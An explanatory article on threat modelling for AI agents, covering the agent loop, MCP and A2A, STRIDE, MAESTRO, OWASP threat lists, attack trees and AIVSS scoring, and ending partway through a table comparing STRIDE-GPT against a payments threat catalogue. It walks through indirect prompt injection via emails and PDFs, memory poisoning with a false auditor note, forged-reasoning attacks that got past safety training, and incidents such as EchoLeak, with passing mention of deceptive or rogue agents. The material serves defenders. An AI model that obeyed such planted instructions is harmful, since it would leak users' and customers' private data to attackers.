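# Threat modelling for AI agents: data poisoning, agent impersonation and taint tracing through tool chains

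## What a threat model of an AI agent contains

Threat modelling means working out from a system's design who could attack it, how, and what should stop them. Software engineers usually do it before they write the code, since a design is easier to change than a finished product. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as reading an email or querying a database, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action until the task is done. These agents read text from strangers while they have access to private data, so they need threat models at least as much as other software does, but the usual methods only partly apply to them.

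### Four questions and a drawing

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. It reduces the work to four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

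Adam Shostack, who helped develop the questions between 2006 and 2014, explains the thinking behind them in the white paper *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024). In answer to the third question, a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Sometimes the best answer is to drop a feature. For example, a company that collects pictures of identity cards at sign-up and never looks at them again can stop collecting them. Shostack's version of the fourth question omits the word "enough", and he means it to cover both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient.

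Teams mostly answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows the system as parts connected by arrows. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists the parts. A process receives data and changes or redirects it. A data store keeps data, permanently or temporarily. An external entity is a person or system outside the team's direct control, and a data flow is any movement of data among these. The diagram dates from the 1970s. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, the critical later addition was the trust boundary, a dashed line that marks where data or requests arrive from a party the system trusts less. Analysts look most closely at the arrows that cross a trust boundary.

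*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a data flow diagram of a real small business's system. The system takes in customers' emails with PDF attachments, checks them, prepares customer records and produces tailored market reports. The diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Language models assist in three of the processes, and Microsoft's workflow software moves the data between steps.

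### The agent loop

An agent has no such fixed sequence of steps. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

1. The agent program assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the model may ask for. Each tool comes with a name, a description in plain language and the parameters it accepts.
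2. The program sends the prompt to the model. The text becomes a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of words), and the model generates further tokens in response.
3. The response is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call.
4. If it is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message without asking for another tool.

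The fourth step matters to a threat model because it adds the result of a tool call to the same prompt that holds the user's request. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the old one, so a sentence from a web page that the agent opened in its second action can still influence its fiftieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation by then. Defenders can also add a check at this step, because the model only requests an action and separate software performs it.

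### Tools, memory and other agents

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers. MCP is widely used, with close to half a billion downloads of its main development kits a month, according to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026), the agent program is the host, which opens a separate connection to each server and enforces the boundaries between them. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not see the whole conversation or the other servers.

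This keeps the servers out of one another's data, but it does less to protect the model. The host puts all the servers' results into one context, so text from one server can affect the model's requests to another. The host also doesn't necessarily restrict what a server does. Codex applies its sandbox, a restricted area for running commands, only to its own command-line tool, and according to Bolin, tools on MCP servers must enforce their own safeguards.

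Memory lets text that an agent reads in one session affect later sessions. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish agents with no memory, agents that remember within a session and agents whose memory persists across sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on the last kind. A malicious document or website that the user opened only once could plant instructions in the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac application, and the application then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

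Agents can also hand work to other agents. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a standard for doing so across companies. An agent publishes an agent card, a document at a fixed web address that states who the agent is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and gets back messages and finished work. Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller learns nothing about its tools, memory, model or plan. The first stable version, from March 2026, added signed cards that let a caller verify an agent's identity (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). A signature helps to establish which agent is answering, but doesn't show whether the answer is safe to read.

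### Why a model can follow the wrong instructions

Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the instructions, so the database can't interpret it as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. A model takes in instructions and data together as one run of text and predicts the next token.

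In one example, a recruitment system asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker who has no access to the system plants instructions in content that the system will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the user.

Developers label the parts of a prompt, for example as user text or tool output, and train models to give the labels different weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the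 label from the model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When they tested the classifiers on a conversation that included some of a model's own reasoning, the text's style affected the scores more than its label did. The reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels and 85% with every line labelled as the user's words.

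The effect also shows up in behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is only a correlation, but a second test gives stronger evidence of a cause. Ye and colleagues got harmful requests past models by adding forged reasoning written in the model's own style. When they reworded the forgeries to remove that style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

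Plain injected commands, however, succeeded no more than 2% of the time against most of the models in the same study, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) attributes the failure of most known attacks on ChatGPT to safety training. But the same article reproduces an email from 2025 that worked in half of OpenAI's tests. It looked like a routine follow-up about a staff restructuring, and it mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. Filters seldom catch messages like this because detecting one means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

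An attack belongs in a threat model even if it succeeds only occasionally. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a program with high privileges acts on behalf of someone with low ones. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the model's input may be able to use every tool the model can call.

### An example: the email assistant

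A small firm that sells market reports can serve as an example. It is much like the one that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied, except that a single agent, the assistant, does the work. Each morning an account manager asks the assistant to deal with new requests. The assistant has seven tools, which read customers' emails, read attachments, look up customer records, read notes from a lasting memory, write notes to it, request quotes from a supplier's agent over A2A, and email the finished reports. The firm runs most of these itself, but the attachment reader is an MCP server that belongs to another company.

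| Part of the threat model | In the email assistant |
|---|---|
| External entities | The account manager; customers, and anyone else who can email the firm; the supplier's agent; the attachment reader |
| Processes | The agent program; the language model, on a cloud provider's machines; the firm's own mail, records and notes servers |
| Data stores | The mailbox; customer records; the notes; a log of actions; the prompt, as a temporary store |
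| Data flows | The manager's request, emails, attachment text, records, notes, tool descriptions, the supplier's agent card and its quotes into the prompt; attachments, quote requests, new notes and reports out |
| Trust boundaries | Between the firm and the senders of email, the supplier's agent, the attachment reader and the cloud provider |
| Untrusted sources | Emails and their attachments; the supplier's card and quotes; the attachment reader's description and results; notes that draw on any of these |
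| Secret sources | Customer records; other customers' emails |
| Sinks | Send email; request quote; write note; read attachment, which passes a file to another company |

The last three rows use the terms "source" and "sink" from older work on software security. A source is a place where untrusted or secret data enters, and a sink is an action where such data could do harm. OpenAI points out that an attacker needs both a source through which to influence the agent and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

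Suppose a stranger sends the firm a PDF containing a request, written as if by the account manager, to include other customers' details in the reply. The model calls the record lookup tool and then the email tool. The firm permits both calls, and the assistant makes them dozens of times a day. An access list that approves tools one at a time would let the leak through, because the fault lies in the route from the PDF to the outgoing message. To catch it, a defence has to track where the data and the request came from, for instance with taint labels, which travel with each piece of data and record its origin. Course slides from UT Austin include a similar earlier case, a Microsoft Copilot flaw called EchoLeak, in which a single email caused Copilot to leak files.

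David C passes on a simple rule for such cases: a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Interpreted strictly, the rule would prevent the assistant from looking up any record after opening a customer's email, which would leave it of little use to the firm. A milder interpretation would let it see only the sender's own record. That would stop the leak in the example, provided the firm can tell who the sender really is.

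### What sets an agent apart from ordinary software

An analyst can examine the 27 arrows in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' system diagram one by one. The email assistant's diagram may have no more arrows, but an analyst can learn much less from it about what will happen, because nearly all the arrows meet at the prompt and the model selects the next call based on whatever the prompt contains. Any of the four untrusted sources in the table can lead to any of the four sinks. With seven tools, there are 7⁵, or 16,807, possible chains of five calls, and the diagram rules out none of them, though most would be pointless.

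Kim and colleagues grade agents' flexibility on seven dimensions, including who defines the workflow, and find that more flexible agents can generally be attacked in more ways. The email assistant is at the flexible end of four dimensions: it accepts text from anyone, decides its own sequence of steps, takes actions that change things, and remembers across sessions. The firm could make it less flexible on any of these, for example by fixing the order of steps in code, but each restriction would make it somewhat less useful.

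Permissions are also harder to write for an agent. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare in advance which permissions it needs. An agent's task arrives in everyday language and can change as the work proceeds, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the agent's permissions have to depend on the task. The paper lists reliably translating a spoken or written request into enforceable rules as an open research problem. The fourth question is harder to answer too, because the same input can produce different actions on different runs. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine concludes from this that assurance about such a system can only be statistical.

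The agent is also hard to place on the diagram. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The email assistant is a process because its model turns requests into reports, and a data store because its prompt holds customers' details during the task. It is an actor because it uses the mail server with the account manager's authority to send messages. STRIDE, the most common checklist of threats, matches types of threat to types of element, so it is hard to apply to an element that fits several types. This is part of the reason for newer schemes such as MAESTRO, which goes through an agent system layer by layer. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations now begin by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. For the email assistant, that would mean drawing another trust boundary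 inside the firm, between the agent and the firm's mail and records servers.

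## How threats are enumerated: STRIDE, MAESTRO and attack trees

A data-flow diagram shows an analyst where to look for threats, but the analyst still has to think of them. STRIDE provides a short list of threat categories to consider, and MAESTRO divides an agent system into layers to search one by one. An attack tree starts from one kind of damage and works back to its possible causes.

### STRIDE, element by element

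Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s. The name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: pretending to be another person or system.
- Tampering: changing data or software without permission.
- Repudiation: denying an action when no record proves otherwise.
- Information disclosure: revealing data to someone who shouldn't see it.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable, or too slow or costly to use.
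- Elevation of privilege: gaining powers that the system's owner didn't grant.

In STRIDE-per-element, a common version, the analyst checks each part of the diagram against the threat categories that apply to that type of part.

| Type of element | Categories to check | A threat to the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | A stranger writes to the firm under a customer's name (spoofing) |
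| Process | All six | A stranger's email causes the agent program to use the account manager's access to customer records (elevation of privilege) |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; for logs, also repudiation | The log shows that the assistant opened a record, but not which email led it to do so (repudiation) |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | The company behind the attachment reader keeps copies of customers' PDFs (information disclosure) |

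The email assistant has four external entities, five processes, five data stores and twelve data flows, which makes 90 combinations to check. Many of these checks take only a moment, such as confirming whether a connection uses encryption.

Teams shorten threat enumeration by focusing on trust boundaries. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) builds on a STRIDE-per-element analysis of a healthcare assistant with eight trust zones. The analysis treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows within a zone are secure.

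For an agent with a memory, that assumption can hide an attack. Suppose a stranger emails the firm to say that, under a new policy, copies of all market reports go to an outside auditor. The assistant saves this as a note. Two weeks later a genuine customer orders a report, the assistant reads the note, and a copy goes to the stranger. The false note falls under tampering in STRIDE, and the usual remedies for tampering are access controls and integrity checks on the data store. Neither would help here, because the assistant had permission to write notes and the note was never altered. The harm came from what the model inferred when it read the note. The analyst might not examine that step, since the notes server and the agent program both sit inside the firm's boundary.

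Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, describes the same problem in a typical review of an office assistant. Mailbox access requires a login, filters check the documents the assistant retrieves, access controls protect the model's standing instructions, and the tools are on an approved list. Every component passes the review, but an attack like EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, could still succeed because it uses only steps the system permits.

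In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) keep the names of STRIDE's six categories but redefine each one for AI. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, repudiation becomes the inability to trace an output to its sources, and elevation of privilege becomes getting past a model's safety training. They tested the scheme on a chatbot that answers questions about a company's products and reads customers' emails. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and the attacks succeeded 80% of the time. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the text of emails, the success rate fell to 15%.

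That result supports the two defences, at least for one small model in a test environment. It provides little evidence about the new categories, since the study doesn't compare them with the old ones. The new meanings may also be too narrow. A request to copy reports to an auditor breaks no safety rule, so an analyst who looks only for bypassed safety training could miss it.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

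Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. He reviews six older methods, including STRIDE, and finds that none gives enough guidance on attacks against machine learning or on the unpredictable behaviour of agents. MAESTRO sorts the parts of an agent system into seven layers. The last column of the table shows which STRIDE categories mainly belong to each layer.

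| Layer | In the email assistant | Example of a threat | Main STRIDE categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The cloud provider's language model | Someone plants a hidden trigger in the training data | None |
| 2. Data operations | Mailbox, customer records, notes | A stranger's email leads to a false note | Tampering, information disclosure |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The agent program, its code libraries and tool definitions | A library contains malicious code | Tampering |
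| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The firm's servers and cloud accounts | An intruder steals the mail server's access key | Denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log of actions | Customers' details leak through the log | Repudiation |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, permissions, privacy rules | The assistant can open every customer's record | Spoofing, information disclosure, elevation of privilege |
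| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, the supplier's agent, the attachment reader | An impostor answers as the supplier's agent | Spoofing |

Layer 6 spans the others because every layer needs security controls. The analyst assigns the system's components to the layers and goes through Huang's list of typical threats for each layer, about fifty in all. The analyst then looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the infrastructure that runs an agent (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's store (layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1). Finally, the analyst rates the threats, plans defences, puts them in place and keeps the threat model up to date.

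The malicious PDF attack on the email assistant also crosses layers. It starts with an outsider (layer 7), uses the agent program's tool calls (layer 3) and succeeds because the permissions are too broad (layer 6). *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, a page in an open playbook, lists this combination as "confused deputy". Under its guidance, analysts of a lone agent can also skip threats between agents. The firm couldn't skip them because its assistant requests quotes from the supplier's agent.

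MAESTRO's clearest addition is that it makes the analyst examine the model itself (layer 1), since no STRIDE category belongs mainly to that layer. But Huang's lists for the layers don't include prompt injection under that name. The nearest entry is "agent goal manipulation", in layer 7, and Huang mentions prompt injection only later, as a threat to conversational agents. An analyst who relied on the layers alone would have to recognise prompt injection, the most important attack on the email assistant, under another name.

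MAESTRO's layers also overlap. In its example of a flight-booking agent, Bishop Fox puts excessive permissions under layer 6 in one place and layer 4 in another. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) sets rules to prevent this when applying MAESTRO to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. It assigns a threat to layer 1 only if the threat depends on the model's behaviour. Changes to a tool's description can go in layer 2, 3 or 7, depending on what the attacker altered.

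The catalogue of 48 threats also records who would carry out each one, at what point in the system, with what access and why. In one threat, an attacker distorts the shopping agent's information before anyone signs the payment, so a valid signature authorises the wrong purchase.

### Lists of known attacks

An analyst who has never heard of an attack may not think of it under any heading, so teams also work from published lists. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has two such lists for agents.

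OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is the more detailed. Version 1.1, from December 2025, describes 17 threats (T1 to T17) and suggests defences against each. Older material stops at T15. The new entries are the abuse of protocols such as MCP and A2A (T16) and supply chain compromise (T17). The same playbook that covers single agents also has a page called *Threat Taxonomy* with its own threats T16 to T47, so analysts who cite one of these numbers should state which list they mean.

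OWASP deliberately doesn't tie the list to a method such as MAESTRO because it believes methods can deter newcomers. Instead, the analyst answers questions about the agent. If the agent decides its own steps, the analyst considers manipulation of its goals (T6), deceptive behaviour (T7) and untraceable actions (T8). If it relies on stored memory, the analyst considers memory poisoning (T1) and false statements that spread from one decision to the next (T5). The email assistant meets both conditions. One of OWASP's scenarios for T1 resembles the false note about the auditor. An attacker repeats an invented pricing rule until an AI travel agent's memory records chartered flights as free.

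The second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, also dates from December 2025. Its entries run from ASI01 to ASI10:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
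10. Rogue agents

In its announcement, OWASP (2025) linked several of these to real incidents, such as EchoLeak for the first and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for the sixth. The fifth hardly applies to the email assistant, because it has no tool for running code, but the firm would have to consider the others.

In May 2026 OWASP also matched the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a security standard for agents that outside auditors check. Schneider stresses the document's warning that a match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". He also lists gaps in the standard, such as the lack of a requirement for a switch that shuts down a compromised agent.

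MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, covers AI systems in general. OWASP describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and case studies based on observed real attacks. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out that ATLAS doesn't include steps for assessing a system. Analysts therefore have to supply their own. The team that studied the healthcare assistant combined ATLAS with OWASP's older list for language-model applications and with conventional threats. According to *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which continues that work, the team then assigned the threats to the system's eight boundaries and built attack trees from the result.

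### Attack trees

The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal. Below it are the ways to achieve the goal, which the analyst breaks down further until each item is concrete enough to defend against. An OR node needs only one of its branches to succeed, while an AND node needs all of them. Here is a small tree for the email assistant:

```
Customer records leave the firm (OR)
├─ A. The assistant emails them to an attacker (AND)
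│  ├─ A1. The attacker's instruction enters the prompt (OR)
│  │  ├─ in an email or PDF the assistant is reading
│  │  ├─ in a note it saved from an earlier email
│  │  └─ in text from the attachment reader or supplier's agent
│  ├─ A2. The model obeys and looks up the records
│  └─ A3. The email tool sends them to the attacker's address
├─ B. The assistant puts them in a quote request (AND)
│  ├─ B1. The supplier's agent asks for customers' details
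│  └─ B2. The model looks them up and includes them
└─ C. An intruder uses a stolen password on the records server
```

The tree contains five routes to the goal, three of them through branch A. STRIDE could produce most of the individual items, but the tree also shows how they combine. Each step under A is part of the assistant's normal work. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses a similar three-part pattern for attacks that chain tools together: malicious text comes in, the agent collects private data, and the data goes out.

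The tree also helps to compare defences. A filter that catches every malicious PDF would close only part of one route, because the attacker could put the same text in the body of an email. The milder version of David C's rule, which lets the assistant open only the current sender's record, would block A2 for everyone else's records, and with it all three routes through A. It would also limit the damage from B, but would not affect C. Schneider recommends testing each defence by asking what happens if it fails. This one depends on knowing who the sender really is.

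Analysts sometimes attach probabilities to a tree. If the steps are independent, the probability of an AND node is the product of the probabilities below it. In the study by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands succeeded at most about 2% of the time against most models. Suppose that the model obeys 2% of the time and that A1 and A3 are certain. One email then has a 2% chance of success. With 100 emails, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The real figure could be much lower, because a model that ignores a message once will often ignore it again, but an attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed over many.

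A plain AND node doesn't record the order of events. In the route through a saved note, the attack arrives weeks before the leak, possibly in a conversation that nobody connects with it. Schneider therefore starts with scenarios and draws trees only for the most serious ones. He divides an agent into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents) and traces a specific attack from zone to zone. He writes each attacker's aim in the format product teams use to describe what customers want. One for the email assistant might read: "As a rival firm, I want the assistant to send me other customers' records, so that I can win their business." This format avoids vague goals like "attacker compromises the agent", which in Schneider's experience lead to vague trees.

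Near the end of his procedure, Schneider checks each type of session for a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta: the agent can see private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. The assistant's morning session has all three. Schneider advises removing one of them, regardless of what the tree shows about individual steps. For example, the firm could let the assistant draft reports but have the account manager send them.

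### Ranking threats by severity

These methods can produce dozens of threats, and a small firm can't deal with all of them at once. Many security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS, takes the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The current draft appears to be version 0.8, whose release on 19 March 2026 Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It uses two formulas:

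uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total is the sum of scores for ten characteristics of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents and the ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak defences or none to 0.67 for strong ones.

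In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false content in a database that a public relations agent uses, and the agent leaks company information. The CVSS score is only 5.8, or medium, partly because the attacker needs privileged access. The ten factors add up to 7.5 and a demonstration exists, so the uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97, or 3.06. With no defences, the final score is 5.8 + 3.06, which rounds to 8.9, or high. Strong defences would reduce it to 5.9.

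Scoring the factors requires some judgement. OWASP gives this agent full marks for self-modification because it draws on the corrupted database, but under the scoring guide, only agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, should get full marks. A zero for this factor would lower the overall score to 8.4, which is still high. OWASP tells users to compare the bands (low, medium, high and critical) and ignore small differences within them.

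A more serious weakness is that the formula bunches scores near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but AIVSS scores only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven are rated critical and three high, so the severity bands are little help to a team deciding what to fix first.

Results also depend heavily on the version. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the factor total. One of their threats is the reuse of a payment authorisation that the user has signed. It had a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor total of 4, and came out at 6.3, or medium. The same inputs in version 0.8 give 9.3, or critical. Under the old formula, a flaw's score could fall if the agent had few risky features, but in version 0.8 those features can only raise it. The newer approach makes more sense, since a flaw in ordinary software doesn't become less serious when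 an agent uses that software. But a change of two severity bands suggests that the scores are best treated as a rough aid to discussion.

The formula is more useful for choosing a type of remedy. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent, such as by giving it fewer tools or a shorter memory, because fixing the underlying flaw would make little difference.

### Whether STRIDE is obsolete

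Critics object that STRIDE was designed for software with predictable behaviour and fixed roles. Shen and colleagues argue that it describes attacks in terms of definite actions by a system, such as opening a file, and so doesn't naturally capture an attacker who influences a model's reasoning. Reviewing one element at a time, as STRIDE users usually do, also misses attacks in which every element works as intended. On this view, a team that completes a STRIDE table for an agent may be overconfident.

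Few of STRIDE's critics want to abandon it, however. Huang calls it a starting point that needs considerable additions, OWASP writes that such methods "must be expanded or mapped to AI vulnerabilities", and Schneider presents his scenarios as a supplement. Shen and colleagues themselves use STRIDE to classify 38 threats to MCP systems, and every one fits a category. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the categories are so broad that almost any attack will fit one once somebody has described it. Analysts need help earlier, before anyone has thought of the attack.

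Other arguments for keeping STRIDE are stronger. Agents still run on ordinary software, and branch C of the tree, the stolen password, has nothing to do with language models. Bishop Fox gives the example of a simple travel assistant that only looks up data in an internal store. Replacing it with a conventional program would hardly change the threats, so STRIDE works for it unmodified. And when analysts using STRIDE miss chains of steps, the cause is mainly how they apply it. Schneider notes that an attack like EchoLeak looks harmless when the analyst reviews each component separately, but not when they apply STRIDE to the attack's whole path.

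For the email assistant, an analyst could sensibly start by applying STRIDE to the servers, logins and connections, and add a trust boundary around any notes that draw on outside text. The analyst could then check OWASP's list for attacks on the model and its memory, and draw attack trees for the two or three outcomes that would hurt the firm most. Finally, the analyst could go through MAESTRO's layers to look for overlooked parts of the system.

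## How many threats the methods find

These methods take time to apply, so a team needs some idea of how many threats each will find. Researchers usually measure this as coverage, the number of threats on a reference list that a method finds when applied to a system. In the summer of 2026, one group published such counts for a small firm's email system, and another group did so for a protocol that lets AI agents make payments.

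### Three methods at a small firm

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the research literature for threat modelling methods that suit generative AI. They narrowed 337 papers down to eight, and from these they chose three methods to try:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE-style threats for each.
- ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) lists known attacks on the three things in its name.
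- ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific parts, such as prompts and pre-trained models, to the data-flow diagram. Its software then helps to find threats, using MITRE ATLAS and a similar OWASP collection.

The team applied all three methods to the firm's market-report system, focusing on four processes (reading PDFs, processing emails, preparing customer records and writing reports) and the data flowing in and out of them. They then matched the threats they found to the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers language-model software in general.

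| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| 6. Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| 7. System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
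| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 9. Misinformation | No | No | No |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four of the nine applicable categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of those four. Using all three methods together would therefore still have missed five categories.

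The AI-as-a-Service framework's failure to identify prompt injection is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The framework includes evasion, where an attacker crafts an input to change a model's behaviour, and this could well lead an analyst to think of a malicious PDF. The team counted only clear matches, so they gave the framework no credit for this. But they did credit it with data poisoning, which it doesn't list explicitly either, reasoning that an analyst could treat data poisoning as tampering.

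The gaps common to all three methods, supply chain vulnerabilities and excessive agency, matter more. Supply chain vulnerabilities come from outside components, such as third-party code libraries, and none of the methods has threat lists or diagram symbols for these. Excessive agency means that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. In the email assistant, the attachment reader is a supply chain risk, and the tool that can open any customer's record is excessive agency.

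OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of its list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that supply chain risks are fourth. Excessive agency was probably less dangerous in the firm's system, which followed a fixed order of steps, than it would be in the email assistant.

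Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods on seven dimensions, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI got the best ratings on all seven, including the effort of regular use. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people, such as staff who trust a model's output too readily. In their comments, the developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and information leaks as the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have caught leaks through cloud services on its own. To adopt a method, they wanted checklists, a short training session, clear ownership and a link to their ticketing system.

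These developers had read a report on the methods but hadn't applied them, so their ratings for effort are guesses. The report included the coverage results, which may have influenced the ratings for finding AI threats, but the ratings don't follow coverage closely. The AI-as-a-Service framework scored higher than ADMIn on identifying important threats, although only ADMIn covered prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn scored lower because much of it concerns attacks on models, and the firm doesn't build its own models.

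### The payments catalogue

Aviv and colleagues analysed the Agent Payments Protocol in much finer detail. Under this protocol, a shopping agent puts together a purchase and the user signs it. Alternatively, the user signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs a purchase within them. The protocol doesn't dictate how the agents and their tools connect, so the team defined five architectures:

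1. One shopping agent deals with one merchant agent.
2. Each of the two agents also has its own MCP server.
3. Each side has several specialised agents.
4. A marketplace stands between the shopping agent and many merchants.
5. Both sides use the same MCP server.

An arrangement counted as a separate architecture only if it exposed at least one threat that the others didn't. The team used MAESTRO to look for threats across 11 attack surfaces, considering four types of attacker, 18 attacker capabilities and six goals. They found 48 threats and grouped them into five families by what fails first.

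The team scored each of the 48 threats separately for each architecture with AIVSS version 0.5, and eight rated High for at least one architecture. One of the eight is poisoning an agent's context before anyone signs, for example through text in a merchant's catalogue. It has a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor total of 6.5, which average 7.4. Multiplying by 0.97, because a demonstration exists, gives 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for High. The others include a downgrade to an older version of the protocol, false data about fraud risk, and leaks between merchants that share a payment service. The team demonstrated all eight on a test system.

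The figure of eight depends heavily on the formula. Because version 0.5 takes an average, even a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 needs a factor total of at least 4.5 to rate High. Theft of a signing key, which could let an attacker authorise payments, isn't among the eight. Version 0.8 would add at least one more threat, the reuse of a signed authorisation.

### STRIDE-GPT against the catalogue

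Aviv and colleagues checked the catalogue against STRIDE-GPT, an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. They ran it once for each of the five architectures, giving it a description of the protocol but nothing from the catalogue, and got 124 threat scenarios in total. A second language model then compared each of the 48 catalogue threats with all the scenarios. A full match had to include the affected component, the failure, its effect and any relevant features of the architecture. A partial match captured the main failure and effect but missed some detail specific to the protocol.

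| Family | What goes wrong | Threats | Full match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | A valid signature covers something the user didn't intend | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Authority spoofing | The system attributes an action to the wrong party | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
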